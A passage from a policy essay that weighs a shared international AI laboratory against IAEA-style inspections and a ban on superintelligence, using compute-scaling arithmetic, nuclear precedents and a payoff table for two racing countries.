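Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* quotes French president Emmanuel Macron telling the Paris conference where EFAI began that "we are clearly convinced that we can win this race". A laboratory with that purpose has no authority over other developers and little reason to wait for them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a sixth team to five equal ones raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 67% when nobody knows anyone's capability. EFAI is too small to have that effect soon,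 because the leaders will not cut corners on safety over a rival they don't expect to catch them, but the problem would matter more if EFAI were better funded.

To bind outsiders, a central laboratory needs a ban on similar work in every country that could do it, a way to discover cheating, and a penalty severe enough to deter it. Large training runs are fairly easy to find today because they need a power station's worth of electricity and only a few companies make the chips. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips this year, and each year developers need only a third as many as the year before. After three years they would need about 3,700, which could fit in an ordinary commercial data centre. A limit on computing power would have to fall every year, and inspectors would have to watch more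 and more sites.

The allies have one strong source of leverage in the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Netherlands, which signed the September statement, could withhold ASML's machines and spare parts to slow a country that refused to join. But this would take years to work, because the country would still have its existing chips, and the United States might punish the Netherlands for doing this to American companies.

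### Inspectors or a ban first

Many people who want international control would therefore start with inspection and leave the laboratory for later. Their model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Countries tell it what nuclear material they have, and its inspectors check the records, take samples and install seals and cameras. If the agency finds that a country has broken its obligations, it can report the country to the Security Council.

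Inspection costs much less than building models. The IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, about 4% of the annual cost of CFG's laboratory. Inspection also covers the companies already at the frontier, which EFAI does not. It has more political support too, since the body that the 21 countries described would check compliance, whereas no government has proposed a laboratory with power over everyone else.

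Nuclear inspectors have failed in two ways. In Iraq, they did not discover a large secret programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. In North Korea, they found the problem but could not stop it. The government expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. Plutonium is also easier to measure than an AI model's dangerous capabilities. An inspector can check how many chips a company used, but deciding whether the resulting model is safe would depend on tests that experts dispute.

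In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026) urges governments to go further and ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Nobody would build superintelligence under a ban, so there would be no need to agree on who controls it. Governments would not need to buy any companies, and inspectors would not have to judge whether a superintelligent system was safe, since having one would be illegal.

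To ban superintelligence, lawmakers would have to define it before anyone had seen it, and set the limit low enough that a developer could not cross it by accident. The ban would need inspectors and penalties, as any other agreement would. It would also not settle how people could learn to build such a system safely. In 2023 Miotti helped write the proposal for MAGIC, which combined a worldwide ban with one international laboratory that could continue the research. A ban and a laboratory can therefore be part of the same plan, and the argument is partly about which should come first.

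### A reason to join

Supporters of a shared laboratory can reply that it would offer countries a benefit, whereas inspections and bans require them to give something up. The nuclear precedent supports this argument. The IAEA has always promoted peaceful nuclear technology as well as inspecting it, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised access to that technology to countries that gave up the bomb.

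A simple example shows when the offer matters. Suppose two countries are racing for a technology worth 100 to whoever gets it first. If there is no disaster, the leader has a 70% chance of winning and the follower 30%. A disaster would cost each of them 100. If they shared a laboratory, there would be no race, the risk of disaster would be 5%, and they would split the benefits equally.

| Choice | Leader's expected gain | Follower's expected gain |
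|---|---|---|
| Race with a 40% risk of disaster | 2 | −22 |
| Race with a 10% risk of disaster | 53 | 17 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |
| Shared laboratory | 42.5 | 42.5 |

If both countries think racing carries a 40% risk, the follower would welcome a ban and the leader would narrowly prefer to race, but both would join the laboratory. If they put the risk at 10%, neither would accept a ban. The leader would also refuse an equal share in the laboratory, but would join for about 61% of the benefits, and the follower would still be better off than in a race. The countries could therefore agree on a laboratory even if they thought the risk was too low to justify a ban.

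The example assumes that both countries believe the promise to share and that neither can cheat. A country that joined the laboratory and secretly kept racing would do even better, so the laboratory needs inspectors as much as a ban does. It also has to be worth joining. An institution with 15,000 chips has nothing to offer the United States or China, and one that could attract them would need the money, staff and company secrets that are hard to assemble.

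Governments could make a more modest offer by requiring licensed companies to sell access to their best models at a fair price to any country that accepts inspections. That would appeal to the many countries that will never build frontier AI. China has its own models, so it would probably want a share of control as well.
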